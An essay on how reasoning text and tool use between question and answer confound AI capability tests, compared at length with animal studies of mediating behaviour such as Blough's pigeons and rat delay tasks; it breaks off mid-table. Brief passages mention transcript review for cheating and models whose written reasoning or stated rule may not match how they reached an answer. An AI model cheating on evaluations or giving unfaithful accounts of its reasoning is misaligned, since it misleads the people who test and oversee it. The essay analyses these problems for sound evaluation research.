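# Intermediate Outputs as Confounds in AI Capability Evaluations

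## How behaviour between question and answer can distort a test

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. Developers and regulators use these tests to decide whether a system is safe to release, and companies use them to judge whether it could take over particular tasks (*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, 2025). Many of these tests score only the final answer, but current systems may write pages of reasoning, search the web or run a program before giving it. Anything a system emits between receiving the task and giving the scored answer is an intermediate output, and it can change what the score means.

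Suppose a tester asks a language model three times for the sum of the atomic numbers of tungsten (74) and carbon (6). The first time, the model must reply with only a number, and it correctly replies 80. The second time, it may write before answering, so it writes down both atomic numbers and then gives 80. The third time, it can search the web, and it finds a periodic table and gives 80 again.

A grader that checks only the final number marks all three replies the same, but they are evidence of different abilities. When the model replies with only 80, that is evidence that it can recall two facts and add them without writing anything down. When it writes the two numbers first, 80 is evidence that it can recall each fact and add two numbers already on the page, but this leaves open whether it could have answered without writing them. When it searches the web first, 80 is evidence that it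 can search, read and add, but it might know no chemistry.

Which claim matters depends on why someone is asking. For a student who wants homework help from a system with a browser, the third trial is the relevant one. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) gives a reason to care about the first trial: if models could not combine two facts without writing out the steps, many complex tasks would force them to reason in text that people can read.

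### How a model produces text

A large language model is a program that has learned from a great deal of text to predict what comes next. It works in tokens, which are chunks of text such as a word, part of a word or a few digits. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) explain in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* that common strings such as "100" and "99" each become a single token, and they attribute some of the trouble models have had with large sums to this chunking.

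At each step *t*, the model takes in all the tokens so far and computes a probability for every token that could come next, written *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁). The software draws a token *x*ₜ from this distribution, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again. The formula is the same whether the user typed the earlier tokens or the model produced them.

Tokens written before the answer matter because a single run of the model passes information through a fixed number of layers, each transforming the output of the one before. A model with *L* layers therefore performs at most *L* stages of computation in sequence before the first token of its reply. If it writes *n* tokens before its answer, the result of one run can enter the next, and the longest possible chain grows to (*n* + 1) × *L* stages. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024)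 cites theoretical work showing that transformers, the usual design for language models, cannot solve many sequential problems in a single run, and that each extra written token in principle widens what they can compute. The paper compares this to a student who fails to do a sum mentally but solves it at once with pen and paper.

In the tungsten case, a model that answers at once must do both the recall and the addition within its *L* layers. If it has already written 74 and 6, the run that produces 80 has both numbers in its input and only needs to add them.

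Even one extra step can make a question much harder for a model. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) posed a question in seven short sentences: three birth years, three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, and a query. To answer, a model had to follow one link and then retrieve a year. Guessing would score 33.3 per cent. Transformers with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), trained on a trillion tokens, scored about 50 per cent, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when 500 tokens of background text surrounded the facts. These models are small by 2026 standards, so the result is only weak evidence about the limits of the largest ones.

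### What a test run now contains

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines an evaluation, in its simplest form, as giving a system an input and applying a grading rule to its output. Tests of earlier language models usually consisted of one prompt and one response. Tests that run over many turns have since become common, and they need a scaffold.

A model on its own only outputs text. A scaffold is the software that turns some of that text into action. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) describes how the scaffold sends the user's request to the model, carries out any actions requested in its output, and returns the results so that the model can continue. For example, if the model outputs a request for a web search, the scaffold runs the search and adds the results to the model's input, and the cycle repeats. Some writers call this software a harness,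 but *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) finds no single agreed definition of that term.

Reasoning systems, which produce a chain of thought (reasoning written out before the final answer), had become mainstream by the time of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Current models reason and use tools by default, so most of a test run is now intermediate output, and the scored answer may be the last line of a very long transcript (the full record of what the model wrote and did during the test). The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has started using AI tools to review transcripts for measurement problems, including cheating, according to its *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*.

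A score from such a run depends on both the model and the scaffold. On *CORE-Bench Hard*, a benchmark on which agents try to reproduce published research, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 did drastically better with a scaffold built on Claude Code, submitted by Nicholas Carlini, than with the one the maintainers had used. The maintainers declared the benchmark solved, but they had also corrected some grading errors by hand, so the scaffold doesn't explain all of the improvement. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of AI evaluators, lists scaffold design among the extra methodological problems in testing agents.

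### Confounds and controls

A confound is something other than the tested ability that could explain the score. It can be unrelated to the model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the configuration of the machines running a coding test can change scores by several percentage points, sometimes more than the gap between the leading models.

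The standard remedy is a control condition, a second version of the test that differs only in the suspected factor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* gives the example of crows that drop nuts onto roads and come back for the cracked ones. To find out whether the crows are using cars as nutcrackers, a researcher can compare how often they drop nuts with and without a car approaching, while ruling out the time of day, the season and the distance to the nearest nut tree as explanations for any difference.

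For the tungsten question, the obvious control is a direct-answer condition, in which the model must reply immediately with no written reasoning. Even then, the model could, for example, be repeating the sentence "tungsten plus carbon makes 80" from its training text. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* addressed this by training models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts and then asking questions that combined two of them. Since nobody had written about those facts before, no memorised sentence could supply the answer.

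A model may also be guessing. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues use the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The correct answer is the United States, but a model could guess that from how often the answer comes up. Yang and colleagues excluded questions whose starting name and answer might have appeared together in training, and still found a significant gap between answering at once and answering after written steps.

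A guess of this sort is one kind of default response, a reply that a system gives largely regardless of the item. Other kinds include always picking the first option and declining to answer. Good test design can stop default responses from inflating a score. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) asked models which of two sentences was more grammatical. They presented each pair twice, with the order swapped, and averaged the results, so a model that always answers "1" gets exactly half marks.

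### Competence and performance

So far this section has discussed scores that are too high, but psychologists have an older distinction, between performance and competence, that also covers scores that are too low. Millière and Rathkopf define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats performs well without competence, while one who knows the material but panics performs badly despite having it. Researchers disagree about which conditions a score should credit, such as whether "ideal conditions" include a notepad.

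Millière and Rathkopf complain that AI researchers use the distinction to doubt good results but hardly ever bad ones. They have a point, because a bad result may come from an auxiliary demand, something a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. Hu and Frank separate this from difficulty. For example, larger numbers make the arithmetic in a test harder, while putting the same sum in a story adds a demand for reading. On tests of analogy, reflective reasoning, word prediction and grammar, they found that models scored lower on versions with greater auxiliary demands, and that scores fell most for models with fewer parameters and less training.

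Requiring a model to answer in a set format can distort a test. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of whether a model can track another person's mistaken belief. A model that could not reply in the required format might still give the right completion a higher probability than the wrong one.

Early studies concluded that dogs cannot keep track of a hidden object, because the dogs did badly when an experimenter hid a reward in a container, moved the container behind a screen and left the reward there. As Voudouris and colleagues recount, later work found that the container was distracting the dogs, which followed it instead of the reward. Other measures now suggest that dogs can keep track of hidden objects.

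A score can therefore go wrong in two ways:

| | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| **Ability present** | Correct result | Error: an agent writes a working script but saves it where the grader does not look |
| **Ability absent** | Error: a model solves a grid puzzle by a rule that misses the intended concept | Correct result |

Anthropic describes a task from an audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of technical tasks for agents. The task asks for a script without naming a file path, but the grader checks only one particular path. Anthropic adds that when the strongest models score zero over many attempts, the task is usually broken.

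*On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's account of a 2025 lecture, describes a test in which her group gave reasoning models grid puzzles, each based on a simple concept such as inside and outside. The models had to give both the completed grid and the rule behind it. When the grid was right, they stated the intended rule about 70 per cent of the time, compared with about 90 per cent for people. The other 30 per cent may point to missing ability but can't be used to measure it, because the stated rule is itself an output, and a model might use one rule and describe another.

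### Carrying, accompanying, interfering

The text a model writes before its answer does not necessarily contribute to that answer. An intermediate output can supply information or a partial result that the final step uses. It can also have no effect, so that the model would have given the same answer without it. Or it can interfere, leading the model to a wrong answer when it would otherwise have given the right one.

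In principle, the tungsten question makes it easy to test whether a model's answer depends on the intermediate number it writes. An evaluator can let the model write "tungsten is 74", change the 74 to 73, and let it continue. If the model then answers 79, it used the written number; if it still answers 80, it probably did not. As an example of interference, suppose the model answers 80 when it replies at once, but when told to show its work, it swaps two digits, writes 47, and arrives at 53. The instruction to reason has then lowered the score of a model that had the ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions related failures, in which reasoning systems produce irrelevant, unproductive or repetitive chains of thought.

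Reading a model's intermediate text gives much weaker evidence of whether it affected the answer than changing the text and checking whether the answer changes. The same report includes two replies to a riddle whose answer is a coffee bean. A model without reasoning gives "sugar cube" and then a line-by-line explanation of why it fits. Because the explanation comes after the answer, it cannot have produced it. A reasoning model lists a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before giving the coffee bean as its answer. That list may have helped produce the answer, but the order of the text cannot rule out that the answer was already fixed when the list began.

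Intermediate output affects a test differently in each of its three roles. Output that helps the model reach the answer inflates the score if the test is meant to measure unaided ability, but it is not a confound if the test is meant to measure what the model can do with that output. Output that interferes with reaching the answer lowers the score. Output that only accompanies the answer doesn't change the score, but it misleads anyone who reads the transcript to learn how the model reached the answer.

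### Cues from outside and cues of one's own making

The best-known example of a confound in animal research is Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when the horse could not see the questioner's face. Hans was stopping when he saw small, involuntary changes in the questioner's expression.

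Pfungst's controls worked by cutting the horse off from other people's signals. They would not help with a model that writes 74 and then uses it, because the model produces that cue itself, whether or not anyone is present. Pigeons in memory experiments pose the same problem when they use their own movements to bridge a delay. In such cases the experimenter has to block, alter or at least record what the subject does between the question and the answer.

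## How animals bridge a memory delay with their own movements

Almost as soon as psychologists began to measure how long animals could remember a signal, they encountered cues that the animals produced themselves. According to *Walter Samuel Hunter*, a memoir by his former student Graham (1958), Hunter chose the delayed reaction as his thesis topic at the University of Chicago. A delayed reaction is a response that an animal makes to a signal after the signal has gone. Hunter (1913) tested rats, dogs, raccoons and children in *The delayed reaction in animals and children*.

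Markey describes Hunter's procedure in *The Symbolic Process and its Integration in Children*. The subject faced two or three similar compartments. A light came on at the entrance to one of them, and the subject got food if it went in there. Once the subject had learned this, Hunter switched the light off before releasing the subject, so all the entrances were dark when it chose. He recorded how long a subject could wait after the light went out and still choose correctly.

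| Subject | Longest successful delay | Had to keep its body pointed at the entrance? |
|---|---|---|
| Rats | 10 seconds | Yes |
| Dogs | 5 minutes | Yes |
| Raccoons | 25 seconds | No |
| Child aged 2½ | 50 seconds | No |
| Children aged 6 to 8 | 25 minutes or more | No |

The dogs succeeded after delays twelve times as long as the raccoons did, but the dogs and the rats succeeded only when they kept their bodies pointed at the right entrance until Hunter released them. Graham described the rat as "following his nose". An animal that does this can choose correctly without remembering the light, because it only has to go where it is already pointing. The raccoons and the children still chose correctly after something had distracted them and they had turned away, so posture can't account for their scores.

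Later researchers called this mediating behaviour, meaning an action during a delay that carries information from the stimulus to the later choice. It makes the delay a poor measure of memory, since the animal can rely on the action instead of remembering the stimulus.

Markey reports that another experimenter, Walton, tried a wider variety of tests in 1915 and found a dog that could wait one minute without keeping its body in position. Hunter's dogs may therefore have relied on posture because his apparatus made it easy, rather than because they couldn't remember the light for a few seconds. The children's scores also depended on the method. Hunter later tested his infant daughter by hiding a toy in one of three boxes while she watched. Between 13 and 16 months old, she managed delays of about 20 seconds, even though she moved around during the delay. Markey thought that the 2½-year-old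 would probably have managed much longer delays with the toy and boxes than with the light.

In *A Reply to Professor Cole*, Hunter argued that the raccoons used an internal cue instead of posture. He called the cue "very probably kinaesthetic", meaning a sensation of bodily position or movement. The raccoon had associated this sensation with the light and could revive it at the moment of choice. On this account, the raccoons also used their bodies to remember, but observers couldn't see it. Hunter's distraction test rules out a posture held throughout the delay, but not a cue that the animal loses and then recovers.

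A very long delay also rules out a held posture as the explanation, since an animal won't face the same spot all night. Markey describes the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler burying fruit in the evening while chimpanzees watched. The next morning they dug within 60 centimetres of the right place on one occasion and went straight to it on another. Markey objected that the ground might have looked the same in the morning as when Köhler finished burying the fruit. Seeing the place could then have been enough to start the digging, even if the chimpanzees recalled nothing absent.

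Hunter later built a maze in which pointing did not help. The animal ran around two loops that shared a central alley. It had to turn right twice and then left twice, always at the same junction. Nothing at the junction indicated which turn came next. Graham reports that rats learned this with difficulty, if at all, while later experiments showed that "higher animals" and children could do it.

### Blough's four pigeons

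Hunter's animals could point at the answer because the light appeared where the food would be. Blough's *Delayed Matching in the Pigeon* (1959) used a test called delayed matching to sample, in which the experimenter shows a stimulus, removes it, and after a delay has the subject pick its match. The subject doesn't know where the match will be until the delay is over.

A pigeon stood in a box with two keys and, between them, a vertical bar of translucent plastic, the sample. Each trial went as follows:

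1. The sample lit up for one second, with either a steady light or one that flickered about ten times a second.
2. All these lights went off for a delay of between 0 and 10 seconds.
3. Both keys lit up, one steady and one flickering, with the flickering one on the left or the right at random.
4. If the pigeon pecked the key that matched the sample, it got about two seconds with a tray of grain. If it pecked the other key, it got nothing, and the same trial came round again until it chose correctly. Blough counted only the first attempt.

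A bird that guessed would score 50 per cent. Each session mixed four delays and lasted until the bird had made 100 correct choices at each delay. Blough used flicker instead of colour to guard against after-images.

Two of the pigeons, Bird 5 and Bird 1, had long delays early in their training. By its twentieth session, Bird 5 was choosing correctly more than 90 per cent of the time at every delay, including 10 seconds. Blough looked into the box and saw that the bird behaved differently during the delay depending on the sample. After a flickering sample, it backed away from the keys and slowly waved its head from side to side, and after a steady one it pecked rapidly at the top of the sample bar. Sometimes, during a long delay after a flickering sample, it stopped waving its head and began pecking at the bar. It then almost always wrongly chose the steady key.

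In the 51st session Blough opened the box to photograph Bird 5, and the bird's accuracy at long delays dropped to chance. It stayed poor after he closed the box again and shortened the delays. For about 35 sessions the bird kept pecking during the delay, but in the same area whatever the sample had been. Shortly before the experiment ended, it again had a different routine for each sample, pecking above the right-hand key after a flicker and above and to the right of the sample after a steady light. These routines were much more alike than head-waving and pecking had been, and the bird often shifted from one to the other. Its accuracy settled between the earlier high and low levels.

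Bird 1 pecked during the delay after both samples. After a flicker it made fast, biting pecks at the top edge of the sample, so hard that Blough could hear the thumps outside the box. After a steady light it pecked slowly at the centre. Here too, errors tended to follow when one pecking pattern turned into the other. Between the 60th and 70th sessions, the steady-light pecking moved an inch or two to the right. The two routines rarely merged after that, and accuracy improved markedly. Blough suspected that both birds were partly responding to their own dim reflections in the shiny aluminium around the keys. At session 75 he covered the metal with grey cardboard, which disrupted Bird 1's routine and its accuracy.

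The other two pigeons, Birds 64 and 71, had long practice with no delay or very short delays before Blough lengthened them. Each also repeated a single habit, but it didn't vary with the sample. Bird 64 pecked at the top of the sample bar, and Bird 71 made abortive pecks at or around the left key. Blough put their accuracy at about 90 to 95 per cent with no delay and 60 to 70 per cent after a 5-second delay.

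All four birds were therefore active during the delay, but that alone doesn't show how they solved the task. An activity can carry information about the sample across the delay only if it differs between the two samples. An observer could tell from Bird 5's head-waving that the sample had flickered, but could learn nothing about the sample from watching Bird 64.

### Did the routines carry the memory?

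Blough gave three reasons for calling the routines of Birds 5 and 1 mediating:

- No bird bridged the long delays without a separate routine for each sample.
- Accuracy changed when the form of the routines changed.
- Wrong choices typically followed the wrong routine.

The errors are the strongest part of this evidence, because in them Bird 5's choice matched what it had just been doing. If it had remembered the flicker in some other way and waved its head only out of habit, switching to pecking should not have made it choose wrongly.

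Another explanation is that the bird forgot the sample halfway through the delay, and that this changed both its routine and its choice. Its movements would then have reflected its memory without helping it remember. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter would have to push a bird into the wrong routine while leaving everything else alone, much as an evaluator can change a model's written 74 to 73. Blough didn't do that. Opening the box probably disturbed the bird in many ways. The cardboard is better evidence because it left the lights and food unchanged, but a strange grey surface might have disturbed a pigeon by itself. Blough also watched the birds only at intervals and didn't report how often a routine drifted. With only two birds of each kind, the evidence that the birds used their routines to remember is good but not conclusive.

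Blough's account of how such routines develop starts from an earlier experiment by the psychologist B. F. Skinner. Skinner gave hungry pigeons food at regular intervals regardless of what they did, and most of them developed odd repetitive movements. He reasoned that the food made each bird more likely to repeat whatever it happened to be doing when the food arrived, so it was often doing the same thing when the next food came. He called the result "superstition".

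Blough's procedure created the same conditions. Whatever a bird did during the delay, the keys lit up afterwards and a single peck brought food at least half the time, so some habit was bound to form. With two samples, a bird might by accident form one habit after flickers and another after steady lights. Suppose it then forgets the sample before the keys light up and chooses according to what it has just been doing. If its habits match the samples on half the trials, it does no better than guessing, but if by luck they match on 60 per cent, it gets food on 60 per cent. The extra food strengthens the habits and the choices that go with them, which makes the match closer. Blough called this a self-strengthening process that could grow quickly from small beginnings. He added that, by definition, the habits are no longer superstitions once they bring in more food.

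Blough hypothesized that only two birds got that far because a bird needs a varied stock of movements before it can form two habits, and long waits between feedings produce more variety. Birds 5 and 1 had long delays from early on, whereas Birds 64 and 71 had fallen into a single habit on the first day, before they had learned to match. If he was right, the order in which a trainer introduces the delays can determine whether the finished test measures memory or a pair of habits.

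The steady decline in the performance of Birds 64 and 71 looks like plain forgetting, and Blough accepted that it might be. He also considered whether some animals keep up a routine that observers cannot see. He cited a 1956 study by Spiker in which preschool children did better on delayed-response tests when they knew names for the stimuli. During the delay, nine of the 27 children said the name of the box with the reward in it, sometimes several times. Blough thought it possible that the children were using the names as his pigeons used their movements, and that they did so silently the rest of the time. Mediating behaviour may therefore be present even when an observer sees none.

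### Activities that help a rat wait

In another group of experiments, the animal had to judge how much time had passed rather than remember a stimulus. A rat got food for pressing a lever only if it had waited long enough since its last press. If it pressed early, the wait started again.

Laties, Weiss and colleagues (1965), in *Overt "mediating" behavior during temporally spaced responding*, watched a rat that spent much of the wait between lever presses nibbling its tail, and showed that the nibbling was related to how efficiently the rat spaced its presses. Laties, Weiss and Weiss (1969), in *Further Observations on Overt "Mediating" Behavior and the Discrimination of Time*, studied five more rats, all of which developed some activity of this kind. Two did so only after the experimenters put pieces of wood in the cage, which the rats started to nibble. Rats made more presses that were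 far enough apart to earn food when such an activity first appeared, and fewer when the experimenters prevented it. When pressing no longer earned food, the rats stopped both the pressing and the side activity.

Unlike Blough, these experimenters stopped the behaviour and looked at the effect. They proposed that the rat used the amount it had nibbled to judge when to press the lever, so at least in some circumstances there is no need to assume that it has an internal timer.

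Their results show that the activity helped. It is less certain that it worked as a clock, because a rat with its tail in its mouth isn't pressing the lever. Anything that kept the rat occupied would lengthen its pauses and earn it more food, even if it had no idea how much it had nibbled. This explanation wouldn't work for Blough's task, because merely being busy can't help a pigeon choose which key to peck. An experiment could separate the two explanations by changing how fast the rat gets through its nibbling, for example with harder wood, and checking whether the time of its next press changes too.

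Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, raised a more general doubt about such activities. They repeated Skinner's experiment with six pigeons, and an observer recorded what the birds did in each second between feedings. Sometimes the food came every 12 seconds whatever the bird did, sometimes at irregular intervals averaging 8 seconds, and sometimes the bird had to peck a key to get it.

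The birds' behaviour fell into two parts. Shortly before food was due, a bird began what Staddon and Simmelhag called the terminal response, nearly always pecking, and continued until the food came. Earlier in the interval it did other things, such as turning in quarter circles, flapping its wings, pecking the floor or walking along the wall. Staddon and Simmelhag thought these early activities were probably indistinguishable from what others had called mediating behaviour, but preferred the name "interim activities" because it doesn't imply a purpose.

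They had good reason to be cautious. The pigeons behaved in much the same way whether or not they had to do anything to get food. When the food comes regardless, the bird has nothing to remember and gains nothing by waiting, so circling and flapping can't be helping it remember or wait. They may only fill the time. These activities also rarely came just before food, which makes it hard to explain them as Skinner did, as behavior that the food accidentally rewarded. Staddon and Simmelhag attributed them to competition between motives.

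This weakens the first step of Blough's account, since animals may develop repetitive behaviour between feedings for reasons other than chance rewards. It weakens his evidence about Birds 5 and 1 much less. Interim activities would explain why a pigeon moves about during a delay, but not why it moves one way after a flicker and another after a steady light, or why it then makes the wrong choice when it mixes up the two movements.

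### Making the answer impossible to point at

Neuroscientists face the same problem because they use delay tests to find out how brain damage and drugs affect memory. In one common version, the experimenter presents one of two levers and the rat presses it. After a delay, the rat gets both levers and must press the other one. The rat knows from the start which lever will be correct, so it can wait facing that lever. Talpos, McTighe and colleagues (2010), in *Trial-unique, delayed nonmatching-to-location (TUNL)*, note that several studies found rats doing this. Another study found that damage to the hippocampus, a brain structure that rats need for remembering places, did not change scores on the test.

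Talpos and colleagues designed a touchscreen task to replace the two-lever one. A square lights up in one of 8 possible places, or 14 in later experiments, and the rat touches it. After a delay, the rat pokes its nose into a food tray on the opposite wall. Two squares then light up, one in the old place and one in a new place, and the rat must touch the new one. With two levers, a rat that has seen the first lever can tell which one will be correct and stand near it during the delay. It can't do this with eight places, because as many as seven could still be correct when the first square disappears.

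Performance on the test depended on the hippocampus. With the squares far apart and a 6-second delay, healthy rats chose correctly about 80 per cent of the time and rats with hippocampal damage about 60 per cent. At the same distance but with a 1-second delay, the two groups did not differ significantly. The damaged rats could evidently see the squares and follow the rule, but they forgot the location over the longer delay. In a later experiment with the squares closer together, they also did worse than healthy rats at a 1-second delay, which Talpos and colleagues interpreted as difficulty telling similar places apart.

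A rat might still help itself in some other way, such as by continuing to face the first square so that it knows which one to avoid. To look for such behaviour, Talpos and colleagues filmed 12 new rats for one session each. They used a 6-second delay and placed the squares as far apart as possible, which made left and right turns most useful. An experimenter watched the videos and noted whether the rat showed any of 18 behaviours on each trial. Sixteen were left and right versions of eight actions, such as turning the head, turning the body or waiting close to the screen. The other two were touching the screen where the square had been and touching it somewhere else.

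For each behaviour they calculated a benefit score. Take a rat that completes *e* trials. It shows the behaviour on *c* of them and gets *a* of those right. On the other *d* trials it gets *b* right. Then

benefit = (*a* − *c* × *b*/*d*) / *e*

The term *c* × *b*/*d* is the number of trials with the behaviour that the rat would have got right without it, if its accuracy had been the same as on the trials where the behaviour was absent. Suppose a rat turns its head left on 12 of 48 trials, and gets 10 of those 12 and 27 of the other 36 right. Its accuracy without the head turn is 75 per cent, which predicts 9 correct out of 12. The head turn therefore appears to have gained it one more correct trial out of 48, or about 2 per cent.

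The rats averaged 72.7 per cent correct. None of the behaviours had a significant effect after the researchers corrected for 18 comparisons. Without the correction, facing sideways to the left seemed to help by 0.68 per cent, and touching the place where the square had been seemed to help by 1.65 per cent. Talpos and colleagues doubted the effect of facing left, since facing right did almost nothing. Touching the square's former place could be a real way of marking the place to avoid, but a gain of under 2 per cent is far too small to explain the effect of the brain damage on the scores. The researchers acknowledged that they could have missed a subtle behaviour.

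The benefit score can detect a behaviour that a rat uses on some trials and does without on others, but it misses a pair of behaviours that together cover every trial. One of Blough's pigeons, Bird 5, waved its head after one sample and pecked after the other, and was right more than 90 per cent of the time after both. Its accuracy was about the same with and without head-waving, because it pecked on the trials when it didn't wave. The formula would have given both routines a benefit near zero. A better check would be whether someone who saw only the delay could work out from the rat's movements where the square had been. Averaging over 12 rats could also hide one animal with an unusual strategy, and in Blough's experiment each bird had its own. Talpos and colleagues did look for obvious mediating strategies before they drew up their list and saw none, and movements as conspicuous as Bird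 5's would have been hard to miss.

### Giving the animal something else to do

Other laboratories have kept the two levers and filled the delay with a task. In *Age-Related Declines in Prefrontal Cortical Expression of Metabotropic Glutamate Receptors*, Hernandez, McQuail and colleagues (2018) tested whether blocking certain receptors at the front of the brain harms working memory, the short-term holding of information for use in a task. Their rats pressed one lever, waited between 0 and 24 seconds, and then had to press the same lever again. During the wait, the rats had to poke their noses into a food trough midway between the levers. The first poke after the delay ended brought both levers back. Because the delay varied at random and nothing signalled its end, the rats poked continuously.

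A rat with its nose in the trough can't stand in front of a lever. Hernandez and colleagues claimed only that requiring rats to poke their noses into the trough "reduced the likelihood" of such strategies, and this limited claim seems right. The rats must poke after either lever, but how they poke could still depend on which lever it was. Bird 1 pecked after both samples, and its pecks differed in force, speed and position. A rat could likewise poke from the left after one lever and from the right after the other, and equipment that only detects a head in the trough would not record the difference.

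Renda, Stein and Madden (2014), in *Impulsive Choice Predicts Poor Working Memory in Male Rats*, sent their rats further away. After pressing a lever at the front of the box ten times, a rat had to turn to another lever on the back wall. Pressing that lever after the delay brought back both front levers. The delay grew by a quarter of a second or 2 per cent, whichever was more, when the rat had got at least 90 per cent of its last 20 trials right, and shrank by the same amount when accuracy fell below 70 per cent. Eight of the 48 trials in each session had no delay, which encouraged the rats to go to the back lever straight away. The researchers observed a sample of sessions and saw no mediating behaviour.

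The trip to the back wall prevents the rat from holding a position beside the first lever, and it probably disrupts most smaller postures as well. But it may also interfere with memory. Renda and colleagues acknowledged this and considered it an advantage, because they defined working memory as holding information in a form that resists interference. It is a drawback for anyone measuring how long a rat can remember a lever without interruption, because a low score could mean either that the memory faded or that the trip disrupted it.

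Lengthening the delay doesn't separate these possibilities, because a rat that has to keep poking for 24 seconds pokes far more than one that stops after 2. Accuracy would fall with delay whether the time or the poking caused the errors. Separating them requires testing the same animals with and without the added task, and neither of these designs includes a version without it. Even that comparison would need careful interpretation, since a rat that did better without the task might have remembered better or might have gone back to standing by the lever.

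Any drop in scores caused by the added task matters less when every test in a comparison includes that task. Hernandez and colleagues gave each rat several doses of a drug and compared its scores across doses. If poking lowers a rat's scores by the same amount at every dose, it can't produce a difference between doses. But it could produce one if the drug made the rat less able to cope with interruption. Comparisons between rats have a similar problem because some may cope with interruption better than others. Renda and colleagues found that rats more willing to wait for a larger reward also reached longer delays on the memory test, with a correlation of about 0.6 over the middle part of training. Those rats may have had longer memories, or they may have been better at retaining a memory while doing something else.

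## Four views of what a test score should credit

Hunter and Blough were studying memory, so for them an animal that bridged the delay with posture or movement got around the test. Someone who only needed a bird to match lights after a ten-second gap would have been satisfied with Bird 5. All three could agree on the bird's score but disagree about what to credit it to.

People who test language models disagree about what a score should credit. Some credit a success to an ability only after ruling out easier ways of getting the answer. Others credit whatever the model achieves with its notes and tools. Some researchers think testers are too quick to take a failure as evidence that a model lacks an ability, and others doubt that scores alone can reveal how a system reached its answers. One person can hold several of these views, but they lead to conflicting advice about intermediate outputs.

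### Exclude the easier route first

The British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan gave this position its best-known form. Under Morgan's canon, nobody should explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would explain it. By the same rule, a tester should check whether the subject could have passed by simpler means before crediting it with the ability.

*Position* (Rane, Kirkman and colleagues, 2025) urges people who test language models to learn from animal research. One of its examples is an experiment that Farrer ran in 1967, in which three chimpanzees saw a sample picture and then had to choose the picture that matched it. They were right more than 90 per cent of the time, but according to *Position*, they had learned 17 separate rules for particular displays instead of one rule for matching.

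Bruner, Bogo and Gallegos (1975), in *Picture Memory (Pseudomatching) in the Rhesus Monkey*, describe how this was possible. Farrer used 24 problems, and each always showed the same four pictures in the same positions, with the same one correct. A chimpanzee could ignore the sample and memorise which picture to choose in each display. When Farrer left the sample out, the chimpanzees still chose correctly. (Bruner and colleagues write that they had memorised all 24 problems. The two accounts differ on the number but agree on what the animals were doing.)

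Bruner and colleagues found the same habit in rhesus monkeys they were training for radiation research. They also calculated how little memorising it takes to mislead a tester. On 40 two-choice problems, a monkey that has memorised 14 answers and guesses the other 26 will get about 27 right (14 + 13), or 67.5 per cent. A monkey that guessed every time would do that well less than 2 per cent of the time. After long practice on 200 four-choice problems, one monkey got 92 per cent of them right when they were presented in reverse order with no sample showing.

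Testers often use new items to rule out memorising, but the items have to be new to the subject. *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?* describes pigeons that learned to match red and green and then did reasonably well with yellow and blue. Their success may not show a general idea of sameness, because pigeons tend to treat yellow as similar to red and blue as similar to green. A reworded benchmark question may also be too similar to a language model's training data to rule out memorising.

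People who hold this view see written reasoning as an easier way to reach the answer, which the tester has not ruled out. In the tungsten example, they would not credit the model with unaided recall and addition until it had also answered directly.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the philosophers Elliott Sober and Simon Fitzpatrick have criticised the canon itself, on the grounds that it is often unclear which explanation is the lower one and that a preference for simple explanations needs its own justification in each case. Farrer's chimpanzees illustrate the difficulty. The rule "choose the picture that matches" is simpler to state than a list of 17 or 24 answers, but Bruner and colleagues found that monkeys which memorised needed about as many trials as monkeys which matched.

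One defence of Morgan's canon is that it rests on evolution rather than simplicity. Fitzpatrick and Goodrich read Morgan as arguing that higher faculties develop out of lower ones, so they are rarer and a researcher should expect them less often. This helps little with language models, which have no such ancestry. A better defence is that the canon only has to give the tester a reason to run the trial without the sample, because the result makes it unnecessary to rank the explanations. Where no such control exists, following the canon means choosing which mistake to risk.

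### Credit the system that people use

A company that buys a coding agent gets a model that reasons in writing, runs tests and reads the error messages. If a tester forbids all of that, the score measures a system the company will never use. On this view, the written steps are part of how the system works, much as figures on paper are part of how an accountant adds.

Mathematics gives the position some support. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, asked which problems a transformer can solve if it may write tokens before answering. They treated the model as a function *f* that takes a string *x* and returns one more token. Running it repeatedly gives

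*f*⁰(*x*) = *x*, and *f*ᵏ⁺¹(*x*) = *f*ᵏ(*x*) · *f*(*f*ᵏ(*x*)),

where the dot means adding the new token to the end of the string. The number of tokens it may write, *t*(*n*), depends on the length *n* of the input.

Suppose five cups stand in a row with a ball under one of them, and someone swaps pairs of cups *n* times. A machine needs only five states to follow the ball, one for each position. A transformer that answers at once must process every swap within a fixed number of layers, however long the list is. Under standard conjectures about computation, no setting of its parameters will work for lists of every length. If it is allowed to write the ball's position after each swap, each pass through the layers only has to combine the last position with the next swap, and *n* written tokens are enough.

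| Tokens the model may write first | Problems that some transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, a small class that circuits of fixed depth can solve |
| About log *n* | At most those that a computer can solve with very little memory; Merrill and Sabharwal knew of no specific problem where so few tokens help |
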